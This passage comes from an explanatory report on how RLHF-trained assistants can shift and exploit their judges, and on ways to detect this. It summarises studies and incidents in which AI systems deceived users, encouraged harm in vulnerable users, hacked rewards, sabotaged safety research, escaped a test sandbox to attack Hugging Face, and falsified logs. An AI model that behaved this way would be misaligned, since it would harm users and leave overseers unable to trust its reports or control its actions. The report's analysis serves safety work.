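| Reweight old comparisons | About 19% more training time in Ackermann and colleagues' test | The old data contain enough of the replies that are now common | The policy has moved only a little and the company knows the old policy's probabilities |
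| Let the models supply labels | More computing, but no human labels | The reward model already ranks most new replies correctly | The reward model is strong and people can check the result |

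## Checking whether the model has changed the people who judge it

Fresh comparisons are a good remedy only if the assistant hasn't changed the people who make them. After six months, users of the tenants' assistant may have learned from it what a good answer looks like. Users who disliked it may have left, and its replies may have become so polished that users miss the mistakes.

### How fresh labels can reward influence

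Suppose that at launch, half of users preferred a cautious answer ("you may get part of your deposit back") and half preferred a confident one ("the law is on your side"). The reward model scored confident answers slightly too high, so training taught the assistant to give them. After six months of reading its answers, 65% of users prefer the confident one, although the cautious one is still more accurate.

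Relabelling old pairs would correctly show a judgement shift. The company might then discount its old labels and retrain on new ones, which is reasonable when something outside the model has changed people's views. But here the first round of training changed the users, so the second round rewards the assistant for that change. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 50% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0, and a 65% preference to a difference of 0.62. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.62 means the best policy multiplies the odds of the confident answer by about 490.

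The company's usual figures would not reveal this. The new reward model agrees with current labels, and the term J in the extended bound falls back to zero because those labels match current judgement. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the process "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives end up in its users' preferences through prolonged interaction. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure it.

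### Auto-induced distributional shift

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the data that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. Their main example is a news recommender that tries to predict what people will click. It can do better by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. Showing people an article may increase their interest in similar ones, which is a judgement shift. It may also drive away users who dislike the article, which changes who supplies the data.

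An assistant can look better just because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 600 of the company's 1,000 users like reassuring openings and approve of 80% of replies, while the other 400 dislike them and approve of 40%. The overall approval rate is 64%. If 300 of the 400 leave, the rate rises to about 74%, even though the replies are no better and no user has changed their mind.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that is present from one that is revealed. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is hidden. A recommender that learns only from the current click has a hidden incentive to change its users, because its training signal leaves out the later benefit.

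They built two very simple "unit tests" to find out which learning methods keep such incentives hidden. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. A deliberately bad prediction of one number makes the other easier to predict next time. In the other, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
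| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but reduces the reward in the next round by a full point. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should defect, so defecting passes the test.

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. Many failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, even though the reward and the task stayed the same. Population-based training is a form of meta-learning (using one learning process to tune another) that trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still optimizes only its immediate reward, but the selection step compares learners whose rewards are affected by their own earlier moves. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −0.5,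 so selection keeps the cooperators.

Selection over a longer period is only part of the explanation, because some learners failed even when selection happened after every round. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation is correlated with high rewards. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed for this reason in three of five runs without meta-learning.

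Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near-normal levels in both tests, though small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of such drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that a training method can increase it.

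A company could create the same incentive by accident. Suppose it gives ten versions of the assistant to separate groups of users for two months and keeps the one with the highest ratings in the final week. Even if each version learned only from single replies, choosing this way favours a version that made its users easier to please or drove its critics away. Moving users between versions every week would be the equivalent of context swapping, but the recommender result is a reason not to rely on it.

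### Whose preferences count

Even a company that could measure every change in its users would have to decide which of their preferences to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The ordinary version has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a fixed reward for each move. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate what happens. The system's action can change it:

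P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the action, and the primes mark the next step. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on the preferences θ, so the same event can be good under some preferences and bad under others.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. Seeing one turns him into a believer who does. The original Bob rates each exposure at −100, the converted Bob rates it at +100, and doing nothing is worth zero. If we add up the ratings Bob gives at the time of each exposure, three exposures are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best policy is to convert him. If the original Bob rates all three, they are worth −300, so the best policy is to leave him alone.

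Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose ratings count.

| Objective | What it maximises | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, as the person rates it then | It converts Bob |
| Final reward | The whole period, as the person rates it at the end | It converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The whole period, as the person rates it at the start | It can lock in early views |
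| Natural shifts reward | The period, by the views the person would have had without the system | It can't help people improve on those views, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how the person's views would have developed | It often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step alone | It allows quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
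| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | The best available policy that every reachable set of preferences rates at least as highly as inaction | It often permits only inaction |

Acting on a person's early preference can also lead them to stop holding it. Another of their examples is Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates every step at −10. The initial, natural-shifts and privileged objectives can all fail in this way.

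Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for language models to the final-reward objective, because labellers judge a response after reading it. A response that persuades them as they read is therefore rewarded for it. Retraining the reward model regularly may not help, because Bob, once converted, will confirm that he wants more conspiracy theories.

Planning over a shorter period only partly solves the problem. It gives a system less time to make up for the initial loss from changing someone, but it also leaves later harm out of the plan. Clickbait attracts attention at first but eventually reduces trust, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose it.

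### Training on simulated users

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether language models learn to exploit their judges. Both used models far weaker than current ones, so their measurements are now mainly of historical interest, but their designs remain useful.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it on the ratings. The four settings were a therapy-like chat, a booking service, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

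Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the simulated user wanted to hear it. In the booking setting, where the tool returned an error the user could not see, the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. The same general pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In a further experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful replies. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to treat the rest appropriately, even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Paid labellers are somewhat safer from such targeting, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it.

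Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this reduced the harm very little. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking setting it led the policy to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and showed none when only 2% of users were exploitable. Adding safety data even improved the test scores of therapy models that were still harmful.

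The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad replies, so the experiment shows how readily training finds such users but not how many exist. Most of the settings also exploit a weakness the users had from the start. The assistant changes what users do, and through that how they later rate it, only in the advice setting, and Williams and colleagues call that arrangement unrealistic. The evidence that personal targeting works on real people is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites some studies in which personalisation made AI about three percentage points more persuasive and others that found little or no effect.

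### Labellers who approved more wrong answers

In the other 2024 experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired human judges. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long text, and 10 students had ten minutes to check each program. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a general reward model and another against a task-specific one.

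| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after RLHF, but evaluators of the reading task more often approved wrong answers with complete confidence. The models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to run.

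The same people judged both sets of outputs and found the new ones harder to judge. The rise in errors therefore doesn't mean that they had become worse judges in general. A company's labelling accuracy could fall in the same way even if it replaced all its labellers.

A later re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), casts doubt on the cause. It found that the training code for the reading task had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer, and that the reward models never received the stories. The policy and the reward model therefore usually lacked the information to identify the correct answer, so training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

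Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories and a newer Llama model, and let the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where the original had shown no improvement. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three settings. For programming, they report that the original training code also cut short about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs.

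Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation, since people often can't check a long text. That is a fair description of many labelling jobs. But their paper didn't mention the missing text, and few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it can't answer. The human results still show that people approve many wrong answers when training has rewarded persuasion without checking the facts. They are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that optimising for users' own ratings has done so in released products. (The GPT-4o update, discussed later, involved the thumbs-up signal in ChatGPT.)

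*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded two small Qwen3 models only for changing a receiver's belief. With a stubborn receiver, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. After 100 training steps, invented claims had risen from about one per game to more than six. The models also invented more claims in two other domains.

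### Comparing exposed and unexposed judges

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The company can approximate this by comparing people who have used the assistant with people who have not. Regular users may have liked confident answers from the start, so this comparison could mislead. It is better to choose at random which new customers get the assistant immediately and which get it three months later.

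Both groups then judge the same pairs at the start and after three months. Suppose 55% of each group prefer the confident answer at first. Later, 68% of the exposed group and 57% of the unexposed group do. News and fashion affect both groups, so the estimated effect of the assistant is

(68 − 55) − (57 − 55) = 11 points

The company would need about 300 people in each group, with one judgement per person, to detect a final difference of that size with 80% power.

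The study must also survey people who stopped using the assistant. In the earlier example, 60% of all users liked reassurance, but 86% of those who stayed did. Surveying only those who stayed would make it look as if users' tastes had changed a lot, when only the mix of users had changed. Comparing everyone who was offered the assistant with everyone who had to wait avoids this error.

A quicker check records people's beliefs before and after a single conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. It also warns researchers to choose questions that won't cause lasting harm. This check can't show whether a change lasts, and unexposed people become harder to find as more people use similar assistants.

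### Comparing immediate and delayed ratings

Advice that raises false hopes gets better ratings before its consequences appear. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated shoppers who asked a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. The true value of the advice was zero if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought lacked something they needed. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid, so paying £500 when the cheapest suitable product cost £400 scored 0.8.

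When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true value fell below zero. The chatbot once falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted. The researchers then had a language model simulate each purchase and its result before the rating. False claims no longer helped the chatbot, because the evaluator could see that the product lacked 8K. Training now increased true value. The evaluators during training were language models, but the new method also did better in a separate study with real people.

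The tenants' company can ask for a second rating once a dispute has ended. Suppose approval falls from 70% to 64% for the old version and from 78% to 58% for the new one. The new version then does better than the old on the first rating but worse on the second. The increase in the drop, from 6 points to 20, is more informative than either drop alone, since even good advice will disappoint some people. The company should also follow up with people who don't answer the second survey, because those who lost their deposits may be less willing to reply.

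Delaying feedback corrects people's mistaken expectations but not preferences that the model has changed. Liang and colleagues define true value with the user's preferences held fixed. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob would approve of the conspiracy theories just as strongly a year later.

### Using judges who can check the truth

For questions with a definite answer, the company can measure directly whether its labellers are getting worse at spotting mistakes. A housing lawyer first marks answers from the launch version and the current version. Ordinary labellers then judge the same answers under their usual time limit, and the company compares the share of wrong answers they approve from each version. For a fair comparison, it should use questions that both versions got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. About 90 wrong answers from each version would be enough to detect a rise in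 the share approved from 30% to 50%.

The lawyer must rely on sources other than the assistant's own arguments and citations. Wen and colleagues' programmers could run code, but they still missed errors because the programs passed their tests. Chandna and colleagues' results also suggest giving the reward model the relevant law along with the question and answer, so that it may reward accuracy over a confident tone.

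### Looking for behaviour aimed at a few users

Suppose 2% of the assistant's users depend on it heavily, and it urges them to send reckless threats in 60% of their conversations. Conversations with this advice make up only 1.2% of the total, so a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 30% of the time.

A more sensitive check is to send the assistant pairs of messages that differ only in what they reveal about the user. One might include "I always do what you tell me" and the other "I'll check this with a solicitor". If the assistant recommends threats in reply to 60% of the first kind and 5% of the second, about 20 pairs would be enough to detect the difference. Since both messages describe the same dispute, its facts can't explain the difference.

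If the company does not know which cue matters, it can look for conversations that the user liked but an informed judge rejected, and then check what those users have in common. The conversations should be of the kinds used in training, because a general safety test may not contain the cue. Language models can help screen the conversations, but in Williams and colleagues' tests the models recognised open encouragement of harm much better than subtle steering.

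### Separating acceptable influence from the rest

Useful advice changes people. A tenant who has learned the legal deadline from the assistant will reject vague answers that once seemed fine, and their new labels will be better than their old ones. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about a collision alert, which prevents the crashes it predicts by changing what drivers do. They want to remove a system's incentive to change people, without rewarding it for keeping people as they are or preventing changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

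Formal models can't settle which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's example can seem desirable if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. If the system influenced Bob to take up exercise that he hates until he is fit, rather than to believe conspiracy theories, many people would want it to persist.

One way to distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence is by how the change in people came about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries. The *DISARM* paper defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. An assistant that has learned in training to seek approval could fit this definition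 even if nobody at the company intended it, because users can't see that objective.

The company can also check whether exposure has made people better or worse judges. Suppose both groups could pick the legally correct answer in 70% of pairs at the start, and the unexposed group is still at 70%. If the exposed group is now at 78%, users have learned something. If it has fallen to 62%, the assistant has misled them, even if they like it.

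Matters of taste have no correct answer to test against. The company could tell users how their preferences have changed and what they had been reading, then ask whether they endorse the change. A converted Bob would say yes, so the company should also ask people who have never used the assistant the same question. Requiring both groups to endorse the change is similar to, but looser than, Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD, and it will sometimes block a change that would have turned out well. When the groups disagree, the company can leave the affected comparisons out of the reward model's training data. The assistant may still influence its users' tastes, but those labels will no longer reward it for doing so.

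## Preparing for capability gains that open new actions

The checks for influence still apply to replies that people can read and compare. If the company connects the tenants' assistant to users' email, the assistant can also take actions, such as sending a letter by itself, which no labeller has judged. This gap would exist even if the labellers had been honest, careful and uninfluenced.

### How a new ability goes beyond the labels

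Suppose labellers preferred firm letters to timid ones, and in every case they saw, the tenant decided afterwards whether to send the letter. Their labels fit both a standard of recovering the deposit as fast as possible and a standard of recovering it with the tenant's consent. The labels can't distinguish the two, because the assistant had no way to act without consent. Once the assistant can send letters itself, the standards conflict, and the reward model's score depends on how that model happens to extrapolate. The policy can also extrapolate wrongly by itself, as in goal misgeneralisation.

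A gain in skill can have the same effect as a new tool. An assistant that becomes good at searching public records might find the landlord's employer and suggest complaining to them, which earlier versions could not have done.

Longer tasks also give the assistant more chances to do something unauthorised. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 at each step, a task of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of including at least one unauthorised act. Steps that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, a labeller might approve looking up an employer, drafting a complaint and sending an email if they saw each step on its own.

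### Telling a new ability from stronger optimisation

Optimisation-induced shift makes some replies common that the reference policy gives only occasionally. If 5% of the reference policy's replies open with reassurance, the company needs about 20 samples to find one. After a capability gain, the policy does things that the reference policy would not do in as many samples as the company could realistically draw. The coverage bound then places no limit on the gap.

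The distinction is not sharp, because the number of samples needed can be anywhere from 20 to a trillion, with no natural cut-off. Reinforcement learning also teaches new skills while it selects among existing behaviours. A policy that is rewarded for a lucky partial success can build on it until it succeeds reliably. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) combines the two in a single concept, optimisation power, which it defines as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. That range grows with model size, training time, finer control and better observations.

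The choice of repair depends partly on whether the company could have obtained examples of the behaviour from the reference policy. If so, the remedies for optimisation-induced shift apply. If not, the examples have to come from a more capable model or from people acting out the task.

### Larger models and the merging car

Pan and colleagues trained agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards by hand, each paired with a "true" reward that the agent never received during training. They varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

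| Environment | Flaw in the reward | True reward fell with size? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
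| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these the behaviour changed abruptly at some model size.

The third row is the clearest example. An agent controls a car that is trying to join a busy highway. The city wants short commutes, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller models merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp and never merged.

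Some invented numbers show how stopping a merging car can raise the average speed while lengthening the average commute. Suppose 19 cars are on a three-kilometre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If the car merges, the 19 travel at 27 metres per second and the merging car averages 20, so the average speed is 26.7 and the average commute is 113 seconds. If the car stops on the ramp, the others travel at 30 and the average speed rises to 28.5. The others now need only 100 seconds each, but if the stopped car takes ten minutes, the average commute rises to 125 seconds. The stopped car lowers the average speed by only one-twentieth however long it waits, but its wait can lengthen the average commute without limit.

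Capability gains other than model size also lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training eventually did so for one flaw that had seemed harmless when only size varied. Finer control over a car's acceleration left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true one. In the COVID-19 simulation, more testing of the population gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly. A company that tests only the effect of a larger model could therefore miss the effect of a new tool or a new source of data.

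In most cases, the flawed and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, even in the situations that the fully trained agent produced, but this offered little protection. The correlation was negative only in the merging example with average speed.

The five failures also depend on how Pan and colleagues defined the true reward. In the insulin task, larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Many patients would have chosen that treatment, but it counts as a failure because the true reward was the patient's expected cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin.

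People wrote the rewards in these experiments as formulas, so the results can't show how often a reward model trained on comparisons fails in the same way. They do show that a trend measured on smaller models may not predict what a larger one will do. The agents were tiny by current standards, and more recent evidence comes mostly from individual cases. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of AI systems that found unexpected solutions, 16 of them new and first-hand. They argue that the abilities of modern models can make such failures worse. Because they chose surprising cases, the collection can't show how common such failures are.

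### From cheating on code to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to exploit one kind of task may also start to misbehave on others. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Through either its prompt or extra training documents, they told a language model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program before any test could run. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where these tricks worked.

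The model learned to cheat on the coding tasks. It also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better aligned with its developers' aims than it was, although the tasks didn't reward any of these behaviors.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also report that safety training on chat prompts restored good behaviour in chat but not on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools. If the same holds for the tenants' assistant, good answers to questions about threatening a landlord would be weak evidence of how it would use an email account.

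In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the main experiments with public models at the UK AI Security Institute. They used two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. When the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most settings. When the models learned about the tricks only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

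The spread to other misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one of the worst runs, the average misalignment rate over six tests was 12.8%, but nearly 11 of those points came from a single test, in which a model can frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The largest model showed hardly any increase after training with the prompt. In some cases the extra documents alone had already raised misalignment, so cheating can't account for the whole rise.

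A KL penalty did not reliably prevent the cheating. In two otherwise identical runs, the model trained with the stronger penalty more often cheated without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues do not draw a firm conclusion from two runs, but the result is a reason to be cautious about monitoring that relies on a model's reasoning.

A second replication, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), found a clearer effect after training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Misalignment rose as cheating rose, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Cheating therefore does spread to misalignment in some models, depending on the model, the training and the tests. In all three projects, the researchers gave the models knowledge of the tricks, so the results do not show how often a model would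 discover them on its own and then become misaligned.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Most evidence of this kind comes from artificial settings. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found none whose results clearly carry over to real use. They rated the evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of reward hacking.

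An incident in July 2026 was real, although it also began in a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack. (METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

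None of this was part of the assigned task, and METR quotes reasoning in which agents recognised this and went ahead anyway. OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the motive. In its technical report, OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI's review of earlier training found cases where an agent received a positive reward after probing or exploiting its environment to finish a task. This behaviour became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model that was mainly responsible. The test may have added to the problem, because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

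The incident supports the view that rewarding success without judging the method can reinforce actions beyond the intended task. It is weaker evidence about reward models trained on human comparisons, since the examples OpenAI describes involve rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that those rewards may have contributed to the July attack, and the rise during training doesn't prove that they caused it. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the account relies on OpenAI's own analysis.

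A better scorer alone might not have stopped the attack. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, but the agents kept going for days to satisfy a rule that did not exist. Their behaviour therefore depended on what they inferred about the reward as well as on the reward itself.

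### Why old labels cannot fill the gap

Importance weighting cannot provide evidence about an action that no labeller saw. If the old data contain no sent emails, for example, there are none to reweight.

In the earlier illustration, the reference policy wrote the email command once in a million replies, and the current policy writes it in 40% of them. If just one of 64,832 comparisons included one such command, that pair would carry about 91% of the total weight. The reward model would then depend almost entirely on one person's choice about a line of text that could not send anything. New judgements have to come from cases where the action has its real effect, or a faithful simulation of it.

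### Testing the reward before training on it

It is best to find a flaw before the policy learns to exploit it. The company can build a sandbox with simulated email accounts and landlords, then have the strongest model available try to earn a high reward there. It can also instruct the model to look for loopholes. People then read the highest-scoring attempts and fix the tool, the task or the reward wherever a bad attempt scored well. The model should be strong because, in Pan and colleagues' experiments, smaller models did not find the exploit that larger ones found in the same environments.

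Tasks with no honest solution make cheating easy to detect. Jose and Stastny's programming tests were wrong, so a model could pass them only by cheating. The company could similarly ask the assistant to obtain a written agreement from a simulated landlord who never replies, so that any agreement it produces must be forged.

Some evidence suggests that closing loopholes works. When Jose and Stastny closed all the loopholes in their environment and trained models on the repaired version, the models had much lower misalignment scores than those that had learned to cheat. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but some still get through, particularly with more complex tasks and more capable models.

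Testing also involves far fewer attempts than training. If an exploit turns up once in 500 attempts, 1,500 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it. If it turns up once in 100,000, the same test has only a 1.5% chance of catching it. A million attempts in training would produce it about ten times, and each reward would make it more likely to recur. Developers of the most capable models also have no stronger model to test with.

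### Collecting feedback on whole tasks

Once the sandbox works, labellers can compare complete records of what the assistant did. Each record should include the effects of the assistant's actions, such as which messages it sent and whether the tenant had approved them. The comparisons should also include attempts in which the assistant stopped and asked, because otherwise the reward model will have no data for learning how to score stopping.

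The reward for stopping matters most when a task is impossible by legitimate means. Suppose success earns 1, everything else earns 0, and a forbidden method works one time in ten. The forbidden method then earns 0.1 on average and stopping earns 0, so training favours the forbidden method. A reward of 0.2 for stopping reverses this, but it also makes stopping better than trying on any legitimate task with less than a 20% chance of success. The assistant would then give up on difficult tasks it could sometimes have completed.

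A grader that checks the method can avoid most of this downside. If it catches half of all forbidden attempts and deducts one point each time, the average reward for forbidden attempts falls to −0.4, and legitimate attempts lose nothing unless the grader mistakes them for forbidden ones. OpenAI is extending its use of graders that judge how a model completed a task and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It has not published measurements of how well this works.

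Human feedback on long tasks takes a lot of labellers' time. METR reports that many of the transcripts from July ran to several million tokens. A transcript of one million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Labellers can't read many transcripts that long, and they may miss an unauthorised email that takes up a single line.

### Helping labellers with AI

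Another model can find the important passages, summarise what happened, or argue that a reply contains a mistake. This may be the only practical way to judge very long tasks, but the July investigation shows the risks. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, spending roughly $400,000 in computing credits over six days. It describes the agents' judgement and reliability as significantly worse than human researchers'. Their work was difficult to check because both the transcripts and the agents' analyses were hard to interpret.

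In one search, METR looked for cases where an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it had run. It found 96 but missed others that the researchers already knew about. All the successful falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI, however, says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, and neither report explains the difference. A company should take its records from systems the assistant cannot change, because a helper that reads a false record will give the labeller a false summary.

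OpenAI reports that its current monitors, which look for misconduct in models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI knew about the incident when it improved the monitors, so they may do less well on new kinds of misconduct.

These results concern investigation and monitoring, and labelling may be easier or harder than either. The company can measure the benefit directly by planting known violations in some records and giving AI summaries to a random half of its labellers. To detect a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of violations caught, it needs about 80 planted cases in each group. It should also include clean records, because summaries that make every record look suspicious would do well if tested only on violations.

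### Inoculation prompting

Developers may be unable to remove every loophole from training. Inoculation prompting is meant to keep a model that exploits a remaining loophole from misbehaving more widely. During training, developers tell the model that the exploit is acceptable or even desired, and they remove this instruction before release. The idea is that cheating against orders may strengthen a model's general tendency to behave badly, but if the model has permission, it may learn only to follow the instruction.

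According to Jose and Stastny, training with the instruction was the most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested. In Jose and Stastny's own experiments, models trained this way still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Removing the instruction after training can also stop the cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time with the instruction and almost never once it was removed.

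Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. They trained one model with each of six prompts, and misalignment on two of the tests was highest under the prompts meant to inoculate. With only one run per prompt, the differences could easily be due to chance, so the results are not good evidence that inoculation prompts cause harm.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives stronger evidence that inoculation can hide a problem instead of removing it. It describes models fine-tuned on data that led them to identify as Hitler. Without a system prompt, models trained with one inoculation prompt gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without it. Under some other prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13%. In another set of models, one trigger for misaligned answers was an instruction to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant,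 which many developers might use.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to look for such triggers. The prompts that brought back the most misbehaviour put the model into internal states close to those produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similar wording did. Researchers have also tried using an invented word in the training instruction so that ordinary prompts would not resemble it, but this has not solved the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every cue tested increased misalignment, and even negating the instruction often brought the misbehaviour back.

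Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could learn the permission in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. All four runs with the documents scored higher for misalignment than all five without them, which would happen by chance once in 126 times. The company therefore shouldn't treat the assistant's statements about unauthorised emails as evidence of how later training will affect it.

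Inoculation makes most sense as a precaution against loopholes the company has missed. It can make a model learn to cheat sooner, and it doesn't teach the model which emails tenants would approve. Before release, the company should test the assistant under many system prompts, including some that resemble the training instruction.

### Limiting tools until people have judged their use

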